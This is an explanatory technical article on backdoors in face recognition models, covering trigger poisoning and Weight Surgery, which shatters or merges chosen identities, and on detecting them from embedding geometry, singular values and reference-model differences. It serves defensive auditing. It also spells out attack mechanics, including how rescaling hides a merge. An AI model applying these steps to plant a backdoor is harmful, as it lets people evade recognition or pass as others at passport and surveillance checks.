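# Detecting Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models from the Geometry of Their Embeddings

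## Embeddings, class cones and the two kinds of backdoor

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden change that makes the model err on inputs the attacker chose, while it performs normally on all others. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data or by editing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many organisations download a model, buy one or pay someone to adapt one instead of training their own. The thesis *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* notes that they give up some control each time and are left unsure how to verify what they received.

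Auditors can look for a backdoor in the vectors that a model produces. Many models turn an input into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that similar inputs get vectors pointing in similar directions. Face recognition is convenient to study because the system decides who matches whom from the embeddings alone. A backdoor in the network that computes the embeddings must therefore move some of them to have any effect. It is harder to say whether an auditor can detect that movement without having watched the training or knowing whose face the attacker picked.

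### From a photograph to a decision

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of a current face recognition system, such as one that might be used at a passport gate. A first network finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it. An alignment step uses the landmarks to rotate and crop the face into a standard position. An antispoofing network checks that the face belongs to a live person and is not a printed photo or a replayed video. The feature extractor then takes the aligned crop, 112 by 112 pixels, and computes an embedding, which is a vector of 512 numbers. The space of these vectors is called the feature space.

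The sizes vary a little between systems. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) uses a popular implementation of FaceNet, a recogniser designed by Google researchers. It takes a colour image of 160 by 160 pixels, which is 76,800 numbers, and also returns 512 numbers.

The system now compares the new embedding *u* with a second one, *v*, which it computed from the passport photo or stored when the traveller enrolled. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, as seen from the origin:

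cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The lengths cancel, so only direction matters. Some systems instead scale both vectors to length one and take the squared distance between them. This is equivalent because the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos θ).

Finally, the system compares the distance with a threshold and outputs "same" if the distance is at or below it, and "different" otherwise. The paper that introduced FaceNet (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) shows a handful of faces under varied light and pose for which a threshold of 1.1, or an angle of about 63°, sorts every pair correctly. It also defines the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts and the share of different-person pairs that it accepts by mistake. A looser threshold raises both rates, so an operator has to trade one against the other.

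The network never outputs a name. An embedding model works on an open set, so the operator can add a person by storing one more vector. According to *DiffMI* (2025), commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google also work this way. A closed-set classifier scores a fixed list of classes, so adding a person means retraining it. Le Roux and colleagues observe that most earlier work on backdoors in face recognition attacked closed-set classifiers. An auditor can check a classifier's classes one by one, but can't do the same for an open-set recogniser because it has no list of the people it will encounter.

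### Why one person's images form a cone

Training has to make two photos of the same person give nearby vectors, because the comparison step does not guarantee this. There are two common ways to do it.

FaceNet learns from triplets: an anchor image *a*, another image *p* of the same person, and an image *n* of someone else. For each triplet the training procedure tries to reduce

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

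where *f* is the network and α a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. The quantity reaches zero only when the stranger's image lies farther from the anchor than the matching image does, with the margin to spare. Over many triplets this pulls each person's images together and pushes different people apart.

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a later and widely used method, trains the extractor through classification. During training, the network has an extra final layer with one vector per training identity, which serves as that person's centre. An image's score for an identity is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and that identity's centre. For the correct identity, the method first adds a penalty of 0.5 radians (about 29°) to the angle, so the network has to place the image much closer to the right centre than plain classification would require. After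 training, the developers discard the layer of centres and keep the extractor.

The embeddings of one person's images point in similar directions from the origin, forming a class cone. The cone's axis is the centroid, the mean of the person's embeddings scaled to length one. Deng and colleagues measured the cones of an ArcFace network on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the standard public test set, after removing any overlap between its people and those in the training set. On average, an image lay 28° from its own person's centroid, and the nearest other centroid was 67° away. On the training images, the average angle between an image and its own person's centroid was 38°, so a cone's width depends on the photographs as well as the network, and an auditor cannot just look up the right width.

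In a space of several hundred dimensions, most images lie towards the rim of their cone rather than near its axis, as Zehavi and colleagues remark of high-dimensional cones in general. If two images of one person are each 28° from the axis and lean in unrelated directions, they are about 39° apart. Pairwise distances in real recognisers are consistent with this. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, compared five recognisers on LFW. For one ArcFace model, the average cosine distance (1 − cos θ) was 0.29 between images of one person (roughly 45°) and 0.996 between images of different people (roughly 90°).

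The second angle is the one expected by chance. If two directions in *d* dimensions are random and independent, the cosine between them averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 512 dimensions that is 0.044, so nearly all pairs of random directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular. This is also why the space has room for many identities. Deng and colleagues calculated the angle between a randomly placed centre and its nearest neighbour, and found that it shrinks only slowly as the number of identities grows from ten thousand to a hundred million.

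Real centroids are not quite random, however. Leroy and colleagues found that images of men and images of women occupy clearly separate regions in both FaceNet and ArcFace, although no one trained the networks to separate them. *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* (Bowditch et al., 2025) reports that in several leading pretrained recognisers the embeddings lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. The cones then have less room than the nominal 512 dimensions suggest, and a check that expects an even spread in all directions would raise false alarms on clean models.

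### Neural collapse, the idealised form

For closed-set classifiers there is a much sharper account of how the vectors should lie. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks, drawn from three families of architecture, on seven image datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In this late phase the last-layer vectors settled into a rigid pattern:

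- The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so that all its training images approach a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With *C* classes the cosine between any two tends to −1/(C − 1), the widest equal spacing that *C* vectors can have.
- The weight vectors of the final layer line up with the class means.
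- The classifier's decision comes down to picking the nearest class mean.

The limiting angle is about 96° with ten classes and barely more than 90° with a thousand. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes the pattern as provably optimal for standard supervised objectives and as the result of a range of training dynamics, so it is not specific to those 480 runs.

A clean face recogniser cannot have exactly the shape that neural collapse describes, so an auditor cannot treat every departure from that shape as suspicious. Spacing *C* points equally in this way takes *C* − 1 dimensions, and one of the training sets that Deng and colleagues used has 85,000 identities for an embedding of 512 dimensions. A person's images do not shrink to a point either, since Leroy and colleagues found that each person's cloud keeps an inner structure. Neural collapse is also a finding about training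 images, whereas a recogniser is used on people who were not in its training set. An auditor can fairly expect only that a clean recogniser's cones have some typical width and spacing, with considerable scatter around both.

### Backdoors with and without a trigger

The best-known backdoors are trigger backdoors, which respond to a pattern that someone adds to the input. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a pair of ordinary reading glasses as the trigger. They added around 50 doctored samples to a training set of about 600,000, and the resulting network identified people wearing those glasses as a person of the attacker's choice. A different pair of glasses had no such effect.

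That system was a classifier, but the idea also applies to embeddings. In the version that Le Roux and colleagues tested, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the accomplice. The backdoored model maps faces with the trigger to a separate region of feature space, regardless of who is wearing it.

A trigger such as a pair of glasses has a practical weakness, because a border officer can ask people to take their glasses off. A class-based backdoor avoids this problem because ordinary, unaltered photographs of a chosen person set it off, and that person doesn't have to wear or do anything, or even know about the backdoor. Zehavi and colleagues altered a FaceNet model so that it matched photos of Morgan Freeman with photos of Scarlett Johansson about 98% of the time. They did this by multiplying the model's last weight matrix by a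 projection (a linear map that flattens one direction of the space), a kind of edit they call Weight Surgery.

They define two class-based backdoors by the match probabilities that result. Take two natural images at random and ask how often the altered model outputs "same":

- A class is *shattered* if, for two different images of that one person, the probability is close to 0.
- Two classes are *merged* if, for one image of each person, the probability is close to 1.

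In both cases, the match probability for pairs of images that show only other people must also stay about where it was in the clean model. Without this condition, the attack would be trivial, since a model that always outputs "different" shatters everybody.

The definitions do not specify how often a shattered person should match a stranger, or whether the images of a merged person should still match each other. This gives an attacker some freedom, and an auditor may find side effects in these pairs.

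Shattering lets a person evade recognition. A watchlist camera system will not match the live image with the photo on file, and a system that follows unknown people from street to street cannot link two sightings of this person. The same person would also fail a passport check when using their own passport. Merging lets one person pass as another, for instance by travelling on the other's passport. Zehavi and colleagues add a less obvious use, a false alibi, in which someone commits a crime in one street while the cameras link them to a sighting in another. Either person can pass as the other because the comparison treats its two images alike.

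### Why a standard test misses them

The natural first check on a new model is to run it on a public benchmark such as LFW, which contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people and includes 3,000 matched and 3,000 mismatched pairs. The tester usually divides the pairs into ten parts, picks the threshold that works best on nine, measures accuracy on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been tested once.

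A shattered person shows up in such a test only through matched pairs of their own photos. The test has no such pairs if the attacker's target is not among the 5,749 people in LFW, and if the target is, each failed pair lowers the score by only one six-thousandth. Merging two people is even harder to detect. Even if both are in LFW, its people can be paired in about 16.5 million ways and the test has only 3,000 mismatched pairs, so the chance that it includes the merged two is roughly 1 in 5,500, assuming every pairing is equally likely to be drawn.

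As expected, the measured effect on benchmark accuracy is small. In the experiments of Zehavi and colleagues, who kept the targeted people out of the benchmark, a clean FaceNet model scored 99.35% on LFW and models with one shattered person averaged 99.32%, a difference of about two pairs in 6,000. With another set of trained weights, the score rose slightly after the attack. Trigger backdoors also go undetected because the benchmark has no pictures of people wearing the attacker's glasses. A competent attacker aims for high benign accuracy (accuracy on inputs that the attacker did not target), so high benign accuracy is very weak evidence that a model is clean.

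*WIP* (Khan, Smith and Kulkarni, 2026), a working draft on detecting Weight Surgery, discusses checking a model file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This works when a trusted publisher has posted the hash of the exact model in use. But companies often fine-tune a public model, retraining its last layer or layers for their own purpose, and the fine-tuned file has no earlier hash to match. Weight Surgery changes only the last layer, so an attacker can pass it off as fine-tuning. Even when a hash reveals a change, it doesn't show whom the attacker targeted.

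### What the auditor may hold

Which further checks are possible depends on what the auditor has. The table runs from the least demanding kind of access to the most.

| The auditor holds | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Embeddings through an interface | Send in images, read off the vectors, measure the angles between them |
| The weights | Examine the matrices themselves, and read the vectors at earlier layers too |
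| Some labelled clean images | Measure the width and spacing of the cones of known people, and estimate how often a check raises a false alarm |
| A reference model | Compare the suspect model's vectors or matrices with those of a model believed clean |
| The training data | Search for the tampered examples |

These do not strictly build on each other. A company may have a model's weights on its own server but no labelled photos, while a customer of an online service may have thousands of photos but no weights. The method of Khan and colleagues needs the weights and a small collection of clean images (64 pairs showing the same person and 64 showing different people), but no reference model. Labelled images, however many there are, show only how the model treats the people in the collection, and the attacker's target may well not be among them.

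A reference model can be easy to get. In the scenario Zehavi and colleagues describe, the attacker downloads a well-known public model, edits it and uploads the result as an improved version, so the original is still publicly available. But honest fine-tuning also changes a model, so the auditor has to distinguish those changes from the attacker's edits.

Published detectors are often designed for defenders who have the training data. Khan and colleagues describe many that are meant to find and remove doctored samples before or during training, on the assumption that these samples can be distinguished from clean ones. Someone who receives a finished model usually cannot do this. The auditor considered here is in that position and has some mix of the other four kinds of access. The training data would not help detect a backdoor like Weight Surgery anyway, because the attacker edits the weights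 after training and the training set contains no doctored images.

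## How shattering and merging change the feature space

Weight Surgery removes the component along one direction of the feature space from every face embedding the model produces, including those of people the attacker is not targeting. It keeps the rest of each embedding. An auditor needs to know which angles this changes substantially and which it barely changes.

### What the loss of one direction does to an angle

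Zehavi and colleagues explain the effect with a globe. They scale every embedding to length one, so that all of them lie on a sphere, and turn the sphere until the lost direction points to the north pole. The flattening projects the sphere onto the plane of its equator. An embedding at latitude φ moves from height *h* = sin φ above that plane to a point in the plane at distance cos φ from the centre.

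Flattening can shrink or grow the angle between two embeddings. If they lie on the same meridian, they land on the same line from the centre and the angle between them falls to zero. If they lie at the same latitude, the distance between them stays the same while both move closer to the centre, so the angle grows. In the extreme case, the points lie close to the pole on opposite sides, and flattening turns their almost identical directions from the centre into opposite ones.

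One formula covers both cases. Let θ be the angle before the flattening and θ′ the angle after it. Removing the heights takes *h*₁*h*₂ away from the dot product of the two vectors and shortens them to cos φ₁ and cos φ₂, so

cos θ′ = (cos θ − *h*₁*h*₂) / (cos φ₁ cos φ₂)

At equal latitude φ the product *h*₁*h*₂ is sin²φ and the denominator is cos²φ. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − cos θ′ = (cos²φ + sin²φ − cos θ) / cos²φ = (1 − cos θ) / cos²φ

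which is the same as

1 − cos θ = cos²φ (1 − cos θ′)

For two embeddings at the same latitude, the flattening divides the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, by cos²φ. This barely changes the distance near the equator, where cos²φ is almost 1, but makes even a small distance large near the pole, where cos²φ is close to zero.

### Why other people's angles barely move

In a space of many dimensions, nearly all random vectors lie near the equator. An embedding's height is its cosine with the lost direction, and the squared height of a random vector in *d* dimensions averages 1/*d*. With 512 dimensions, a typical height is 0.044, or about 2.5° of latitude. The heights of two random vectors differ by at most √(2/*d*) on average, which is 0.06 here, so treating their latitudes as equal introduces little error. The average of cos²φ is (*d* − 1)/*d*, or 511/512.

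Dividing a distance by 511/512 increases it by about 0.2%. An angle of 90° between the embeddings of two strangers grows by about 0.1°, and an angle of 48° between those of two photos of an uninvolved person grows by about 0.05°. Angles between strangers in a real recogniser scatter by several degrees around 90°, so an auditor could not detect a shift this small without the original model's angle for the same pair.

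The side effect is larger for people who resemble the target. In the ArcFace network that Deng and colleagues measured, the average angle between a person's centroid and its nearest neighbour was 67°. Suppose the lost direction is the target's centroid and a bystander's centroid lies 67° from it. If the bystander's photos lie 35° from their own centroid, their height is about 0.32, and by the formula the angle between a typical pair grows from 48° to about 51°. Most of those pairs would still match, but a few already close to the threshold would not.

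### A shattered person

When the lost direction is the centroid of one person's cone, that person's images are the ones near the pole. An image's embedding then has two parts:

*v* = cos α · *c* + sin α · *r*

Here *c* is the centroid and α is the angle between the image and *c*. The residual *r* is a unit vector perpendicular to *c* that represents how this photo differs from the person's average photo, for example in pose or lighting.

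Suppose every photo lies 35° from the centroid and the residuals of different photos are perpendicular. In the clean model, the cosine between two photos is cos²35° = 0.67, an angle of about 48°. The flattening deletes the component along the centroid, which all the photos share, and leaves sin α · *r*, a vector of length 0.57. The comparison step ignores length, so the angle between two photos becomes the angle between their residuals, 90°. The formula gives the same result. The photos were at latitude 55°, where cos²55° = 0.33, and dividing their original cosine distance of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 by 0.33 gives 1, the cosine distance at 90°.

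So two photos of the target are now as far apart as two photos of strangers. A system with a matching threshold like the 63° in the FaceNet paper's example would easily reject the pair. The cone's members have scattered in all directions rather than moving together to another part of the space, where an auditor might look for them.

Zehavi and colleagues also show the effect in a three-dimensional feature space, which can be drawn. They trained a network with a feature layer of this size to classify handwritten digits, and each digit's vectors formed a cone. When they flattened the space along the axis of one cone, that digit's vectors spread all the way around a circle, while the other nine digits stayed within fairly narrow arcs.

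The definition of shattering does not rule out a shattered person starting to match strangers, but this is unlikely in the worked example. If a stranger's embedding is perpendicular to the target's centroid, any similarity between the stranger and one of the target's photos comes only from the photo's residual. Deleting the centroid component and rescaling to unit length multiplies the cosine between them by 1/sin 35°, or about 1.7. A chance cosine of 0.044 therefore rises to 0.077, well below the 0.45 needed for a match at the 63° threshold. An auditor who searches for false matches between a shattered person and other people will probably find few.

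The example's weak point is its assumption about residuals. Leroy and colleagues found that attributes such as hair colour and image contrast also affect a face's position in the feature space, and photos that share such an attribute probably have residuals that point in similar directions. Shattering leaves those pairs less than 90° apart. With a threshold of 63°, two photos of a shattered person still match if their residuals are within 63° of each other, as might happen with two frames from one video. An auditor who tests a person with near-duplicate photos could therefore miss the backdoor, and should use photos from different occasions.

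### Two merged people

A merge removes the direction of the difference between two people's centroids, A and B. If the centroids are perpendicular, as those of two unrelated people roughly are, and the difference points north, then A lies at 45° north and B at 45° south on the same meridian. Projection onto the equatorial plane puts both centroids on the same line from the centre, so the two people's cones lie on top of each other.

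Their images again lie 35° from their own centroids, with all residuals perpendicular to one another and to both centroids. The height of an image is cos 35° × sin 45° = 0.58, above the plane for A and below it for B, which is a latitude of about 35.4°. A photo of A and a photo of B start at 90°, so cos θ is zero, and their heights have opposite signs, so *h*₁*h*₂ is −0.336. The general formula gives

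cos θ′ = (0 + 0.336) / 0.664 = 0.505

which is an angle of about 60°. Two photos of A start at 48° and have heights of the same sign:

cos θ′ = (0.671 − 0.336) / 0.664 = 0.505

After the merge, pairs of photos of one person and pairs that mix the two people are both about 60° apart, so the angle no longer distinguishes them. But the merge also pushes each person's own photos further apart. Because 60° is only slightly below a threshold of 63°, some of those pairs will fail to match.

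Zehavi and colleagues estimate a larger widening. They place the images at latitudes of about 45°, which is right for very narrow cones, and conclude that the squared distance within each class doubles. For images 35° from their centroid, the factor is 1.5. Doubling would have taken the pairs from 48° to 70°, past the threshold. The result depends a good deal on the cones' initial width. In the calculation that gives 1.5, images 30° from their centroid are 53° apart after the merge, and images 40° from it are 65° apart.

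An attacker can undo the widening, so an auditor can't rely on it as a sign of a merge. The cone widens because the flattening shortens the part that the photos have in common, from 0.82 to 0.58 in the example, while the residuals keep their length. Scaling by √2 along the shared axis restores the common part to 0.82 and returns the angle between every pair of photos, mixed or not, to 48°. The merged cone is then as wide as an ordinary person's. The scaling slightly distorts the space for other people near that axis, so a larger factor makes the merge more reliable but lowers benign accuracy more.

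| Pair of photos | Clean | A shattered | A and B merged | Merged and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of A | 48° | 90° | 60° | 48° |
| One of A, one of B | 90° | 90° | 60° | 48° |
| Two of an unrelated person | 48° | 48° | 48° | 48° |

Width alone is therefore not a reliable sign of a merge. In the last column, each person's photos are as close together as they were in the clean model, and only the angle between A and B is abnormal. An auditor can measure that angle only by comparing photos of A with photos of B. Shattering is easier to detect because it requires photos of only the affected person. The flattening also reduces the rank of the final layer's weights by one, which an auditor can detect unless the attacker covers it up.

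### The experiments on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested both backdoors on an open-source version of FaceNet with two sets of weights, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace, both public collections of face photographs. They measured benign accuracy on LFW and on a harder variant, SLLFW, which uses the same people and images but has 3,000 mismatched pairs of people who look alike. Human testers score about 92% on SLLFW.

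The targets came from a third collection, which consists of celebrity photographs. For each attack, the researchers computed the lost direction from 90% of a target's photos and tested on the other 10%, so the success rates are for photos not used in the edit. In each setting, they ran ten attacks on each of the benchmark's ten standard splits, for a total of 100. Each attack used a fresh copy of the clean model and a randomly chosen target.

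The attack success rate is the share of held-out pairs on which the altered model errs as intended. The held-out pairs are all pairs of photos of the target for shattering, and all pairs with one photo of each of the two merged people for merging.

| Training images | Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after shattering | Shattering success | Accuracy after merging | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
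| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

Benign accuracy fell by at most 0.16 percentage points after shattering and 0.19 after merging, and in two cases it rose by 0.03. Both of the largest drops were on SLLFW, where a score near 95% on 6,000 pairs has a sampling error of roughly 0.3 points. An auditor who has only the altered model's score could not distinguish a drop that small from sampling error.

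Shattering worked almost every time in all four settings. Merging worked less well, and much less well on SLLFW, even though the attack was the same. The researchers chose the most accurate threshold for each benchmark, and SLLFW's is a smaller angle because its makers used another recogniser to pick mismatched pairs that are close together in feature space. So some merged pairs that pass as matches under LFW's looser threshold fail under SLLFW's stricter one. A shattered pair only has to exceed the threshold, so the stricter threshold makes shattering slightly more successful.

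Zehavi and colleagues point out that an operator can weaken merging by using SLLFW to choose the threshold. This is easy to do and doesn't require suspecting any particular model. However, the stricter threshold rejects more genuine pairs, and it doesn't help against shattering. Even for the lowest figure in the table, two thirds of the mixed pairs matched, and someone travelling on another person's passport may need only one match.

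On both benchmarks, merging worked somewhat less well on the weights trained on CASIA-WebFace than on the others. These weights also belong to the less accurate recogniser. The worked example suggests a possible link, because a less accurate network probably has wider cones and wide cones merge badly, but the experiment did not test this.

Merging also works on people who look very different. The researchers tried four pairs of celebrities chosen to differ in sex, skin colour or age, including Rihanna with Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama with Elon Musk. Success ranged from 98.14% to 98.47%, compared with an average of 94.82% for random pairs with the same weights and benchmark. An auditor who skips unlikely pairs to save time could therefore miss a backdoor. These pairs are also no different geometrically, since two unrelated people are about 90° apart in the feature space whether or not a human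 would confuse them.

For comparison, Zehavi and colleagues cite one earlier attack that changed the weights of an open-set recogniser so that one person passed as another. It searched for these changes by trial and error and succeeded about 37% of the time on average.

### Several backdoors in one model

Each backdoor of this kind uses up one direction in the feature space, and a 512-dimensional space has room for many. Zehavi and colleagues shattered ten celebrities one after another in the same model, treating it each time as if it were clean. They chose the ten people with the most photos in their collection, expecting these faces to be the ones a model would recognise best and the hardest to shatter.

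Success rates ranged from 97.02% to 98.31% when each model had one celebrity shattered, and from 96.39% to 97.81% when all ten were shattered in one model. No celebrity's rate changed by more than 1.01 percentage points. Merging four pairs in one model worked about as well, with rates of 97.91% to 99.07%. Several attackers could therefore each add a backdoor to the same public model without knowing about each other, so an auditor who finds one backdoor should consider that there may be more.

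Accuracy on everyone else falls further as more people are shattered or merged. Benign accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 98.87% with ten shattered people and to 98.98% with four merged pairs. The first drop is about 29 more errors in 6,000 test pairs, which is too many for an auditor who knows the original score to put down to chance. But the drop is smaller than the gap between the two clean sets of weights, so to an auditor without the original score, 98.87% looks like an ordinary result for a slightly weaker model.

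By the earlier calculation, flattening ten random directions would hardly matter. The factor would be 502/512, and the angle between two photos 48° apart would widen by about half a degree. Zehavi and colleagues explain that the loss accumulates because removing several directions also removes every combination of them, which widens the cone of any person near the space they span. Faces are also not spread at random, and ten celebrities who look similar may well share that part of the space with many other people.

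### A second test, and newer recognisers

In their working draft *Identifying Weight Surgery Attacks in Siamese Networks*, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) repeated the attack on FaceNet. They made 1,000 models with one merged pair each and 1,000 with four shattered people each. In their plots, the cosine distances for merged pairs fall largely within the range for ordinary same-person pairs, which is consistent with the geometry of merging.

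Shattering was less tidy, as the distances between photos of a shattered person only partly overlapped those between different people. Khan and colleagues describe the widening as varying from 0 to 180°, whereas in the worked example every pair goes from 48° to 90°. Success rates could still exceed 97% because a pair counts as a success once it passes the threshold, even if it doesn't reach 90°. A shattered person's photos may therefore form a loose, uneven scatter with some pairs still close together, and an auditor's check that expects every pair to be perpendicular would miss part of that scatter.

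Khan and colleagues also found a limit to the number of people an attacker can shatter. In a model with 57 shattered people, the distances between a target's photos lay between the usual same-person and different-person ranges, and the model again recognised some pairs of photos as matches. Merging kept working as they added pairs of people, but benign accuracy fell more. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to pick only a few targets, which also leaves an auditor fewer affected people to find.

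Both sets of experiments used FaceNet, a 2015 design. Zehavi and colleagues chose it because the maintainers of LFW listed it as the most accurate method with a peer-reviewed publication. In Zehavi and colleagues' own tests, it also beat the best published score on SLLFW. Many recognisers now in use were trained with later methods such as ArcFace, and the percentages above may not hold for them.

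In the only test on newer systems, Bowditch et al. found that Weight Surgery performs worse on the recognisers whose embeddings lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. They call this a weak defence and propose a way for attackers to get around it. An auditor can expect the simplest form of the attack to succeed less often on a newer model than it did on FaceNet, but should not treat the model's design as protection.

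## Checking the final layer's weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for Weight Surgery without any photographs. The attack changes only the matrix of the last linear layer, so any trace in the weights must be in that matrix. The clean version, *W*, has one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each number in the layer's input. If the previous layer outputs the vector *z*, the embedding is *Wz*.

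### Singular values in a small example

Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input directions that a matrix maps to perpendicular output directions. The factor by which the matrix stretches each input direction is called a singular value.

The matrix *W* with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) stretches the input direction (1, 1) by a factor of 6.71 and turns it towards (1, 3). It stretches (1, −1) by 2.24 and turns it towards (3, −1). These two factors are the singular values of *W*. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero, so *W* has rank two. This is the highest rank possible for a matrix of its size, called full rank, and it means the outputs of *W* can point anywhere in the plane.

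Now suppose an attacker removes the direction *x* = (0.6, 0.8) from the outputs. The projection that does this is

P = I − xxᵀ

where *I* is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The edited matrix *PW* has the rows (0, −2.4) and (0, 1.8), and its singular values are 3 and 0. All its outputs lie on one line, perpendicular to *x*. The decomposition also returns the output direction that goes with each singular value, and the one that goes with the zero is *x* itself (or −*x*, since the sign is arbitrary). An auditor who has only the edited matrix can therefore recover the direction that the attacker removed.

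### Why a zero is suspicious

A matrix with at least as many columns as rows has a zero singular value only if some weighted sum of its rows cancels exactly in every column. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them in noisy steps, so such a cancellation is very unlikely. Zehavi and colleagues expect a trained last layer to have full rank because of this noise. The argument fails for a layer with fewer columns than rows, which has zero singular values even before training. Zehavi and colleagues note that the last layers of four popular recognisers (FaceNet, OpenFace, MaskedFace and SphereFace) have over 200 more columns than rows.

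A plain projection adds one zero singular value for each direction it removes, so a model with ten shattered people should have ten. Zehavi and colleagues confirmed by experiment that the attack barely affects the distribution of the other singular values. This is because removing one direction leaves each remaining singular value between the value at the same position in the clean matrix's list and the next one down. In the small example, 3 lies between 6.71 and 2.24. A real recogniser has 512 singular values, most of them close to their neighbours, so most can change only slightly. The auditor should therefore look for zeros at the bottom of the list rather than a general distortion.

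In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a singular value that should be zero comes out at very roughly a ten-millionth of the largest one. The rank that software reports therefore depends on the cutoff it uses, so it is safer to sort the singular values and look for a gap.

In FaceNet, a batch normalisation layer follows the last linear layer. In a finished model, it multiplies each output by a fixed factor and adds a fixed shift. If none of the factors is zero, the multiplication can't create or remove a zero singular value, but it does change the direction that goes with the zero. An auditor who wants to use that direction should first multiply the factors into *W*.

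A zero singular value also doesn't prove an attack. Developers sometimes drop a layer's weakest directions to compress it, or remove a direction so that the embeddings no longer reveal some attribute. An auditor can infer from the spectrum (the full list of singular values) that someone probably removed a direction, but not why.

### From the lost direction to a name

The auditor may be able to answer that question from the lost direction. The attacker shatters a person by removing the direction of that person's centroid, so the auditor can compare the lost direction with the centroids of known people. These centroids have to come from a reference model, such as the public original, because the audited model's embeddings are all perpendicular to the lost direction and everyone's cosine with it would be zero.

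The target should stand out clearly from everyone else in the auditor's collection. In the previous section's worked example, photos are 35° from their centroid and their residuals are unrelated. If the attacker averaged ten photos of the target and the auditor averages ten others, the two averages are about 18° apart, a cosine of 0.95. If the auditor has only one photo of the target, the cosine would be about 0.80. For a stranger, it would typically be within a few hundredths of zero, and for someone whose centroid is 67° from the target's, it would be 0.39.

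To merge two people, the attacker instead removes the direction of the difference between their centroids. If the centroids are perpendicular, this direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with one and −0.71 with the other. Large cosines of opposite sign for two people therefore suggest a merge.

With several backdoors in one model, the decomposition returns several directions that go with zeros. These may be any perpendicular set that spans the same subspace, so none of them has to be anyone's centroid. The auditor should instead scale each person's centroid to length one and measure the length of its projection onto the subspace. This length is close to 1 for a shattered person and about 0.7 for a merged one. For a stranger, when ten directions have been lost, it is typically √(10/512), or about 0.14.

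Zehavi and colleagues propose the rank test only to detect the attack. The identification step is a deduction from how they construct the projection, so these figures are estimates, not measurements. The step also works only if the auditor has photos of the target. If nobody in the collection matches the lost direction, the auditor can keep it and compare it with new people as they enrol.

### Subtracting a reference model

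Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant of Weight Surgery that keeps the matrix at full rank and its spectrum close to the original, so a normal spectrum doesn't clear a model. An auditor with a reference model can make a second check by subtracting its last matrix from the suspect's. For a plain projection the result is

PW − W = −x(xᵀW)

Here *x* is a column of numbers and *x*ᵀ*W* is a row. A column times a row always gives a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of *x*. In the small example, *x*ᵀ*W* is (5, 4) and the difference has the rows (−3, −2.4) and (−4, −3.2). Both of its columns are multiples of (0.6, 0.8).

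In a real recogniser, the last layer has hundreds of thousands of weights, and the edit changes nearly all of them. A list of the changed weights would look much like the result of fine-tuning. But the changes, taken together as a matrix, are the product of a single column and a single row. Singular value decomposition of the difference shows this, because only one singular value is above zero.

A merge may include the scaling that narrows the merged cone again. If *m* is the unit vector midway between the two centroids and *s* the scaling factor, about 1.41 for perpendicular centroids, the difference is

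−x(xᵀW) + (s − 1)m(mᵀW)

This has rank two at most. The directions *x* and *m* span the same plane as the two people's centroids, so both centroids (computed with the reference model) lie almost entirely within the plane the auditor recovers. Shattering the same two people would give the same plane, but the auditor can distinguish the two cases because shattering removes both directions, while the merge removes one and lengthens the other.

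The subtraction may also help when the spectrum looks normal, because an edit that leaves no zero singular value can still produce a low-rank difference. For example, adding 1 to the last entry of the small example matrix gives the rows (3, 0) and (4, 6). The new matrix still has full rank, but its difference from the old one has rank one. This too is a deduction. Zehavi and colleagues did not test any comparison with a reference model, and an attacker who expected one could make further changes to the layer.

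The reference has to be the model that the suspect model was trained from. Two networks that started from different random weights differ in almost every weight, even if they recognise faces equally well, so subtracting one network's weights from the other's shows nothing useful.

### Honest changes to the last layer

Khan and colleagues call an edit confined to the last layer "indistinguishable from fine-tuning". This is true if an auditor checks only which layers changed. The difference matrix contains more information, and in simple cases it may well be enough to distinguish such an edit from fine-tuning. The comparisons below are derived from the algebra and have not been tested experimentally.

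In ordinary fine-tuning, each training image changes *W* by the correction to the image's embedding (a column) times the vector that the layer received (a row). One training step on a batch of 32 images therefore changes *W* by a matrix of rank 32 at most, but after thousands of steps the total change will usually have full rank. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This adds a multiple of *W*, which has full rank, to the total change.

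Fine-tuning can still concentrate changes in a few directions, for instance when all the new photos come from one camera with unusual lighting. The auditor should check the size of the change as well as its rank. The edit that shatters a person contributes a singular value equal to the length of *x*ᵀ*W*, which is at least as large as the smallest singular value of *W* and often as large as a typical one. Light fine-tuning normally changes a matrix much less than that in any single direction.

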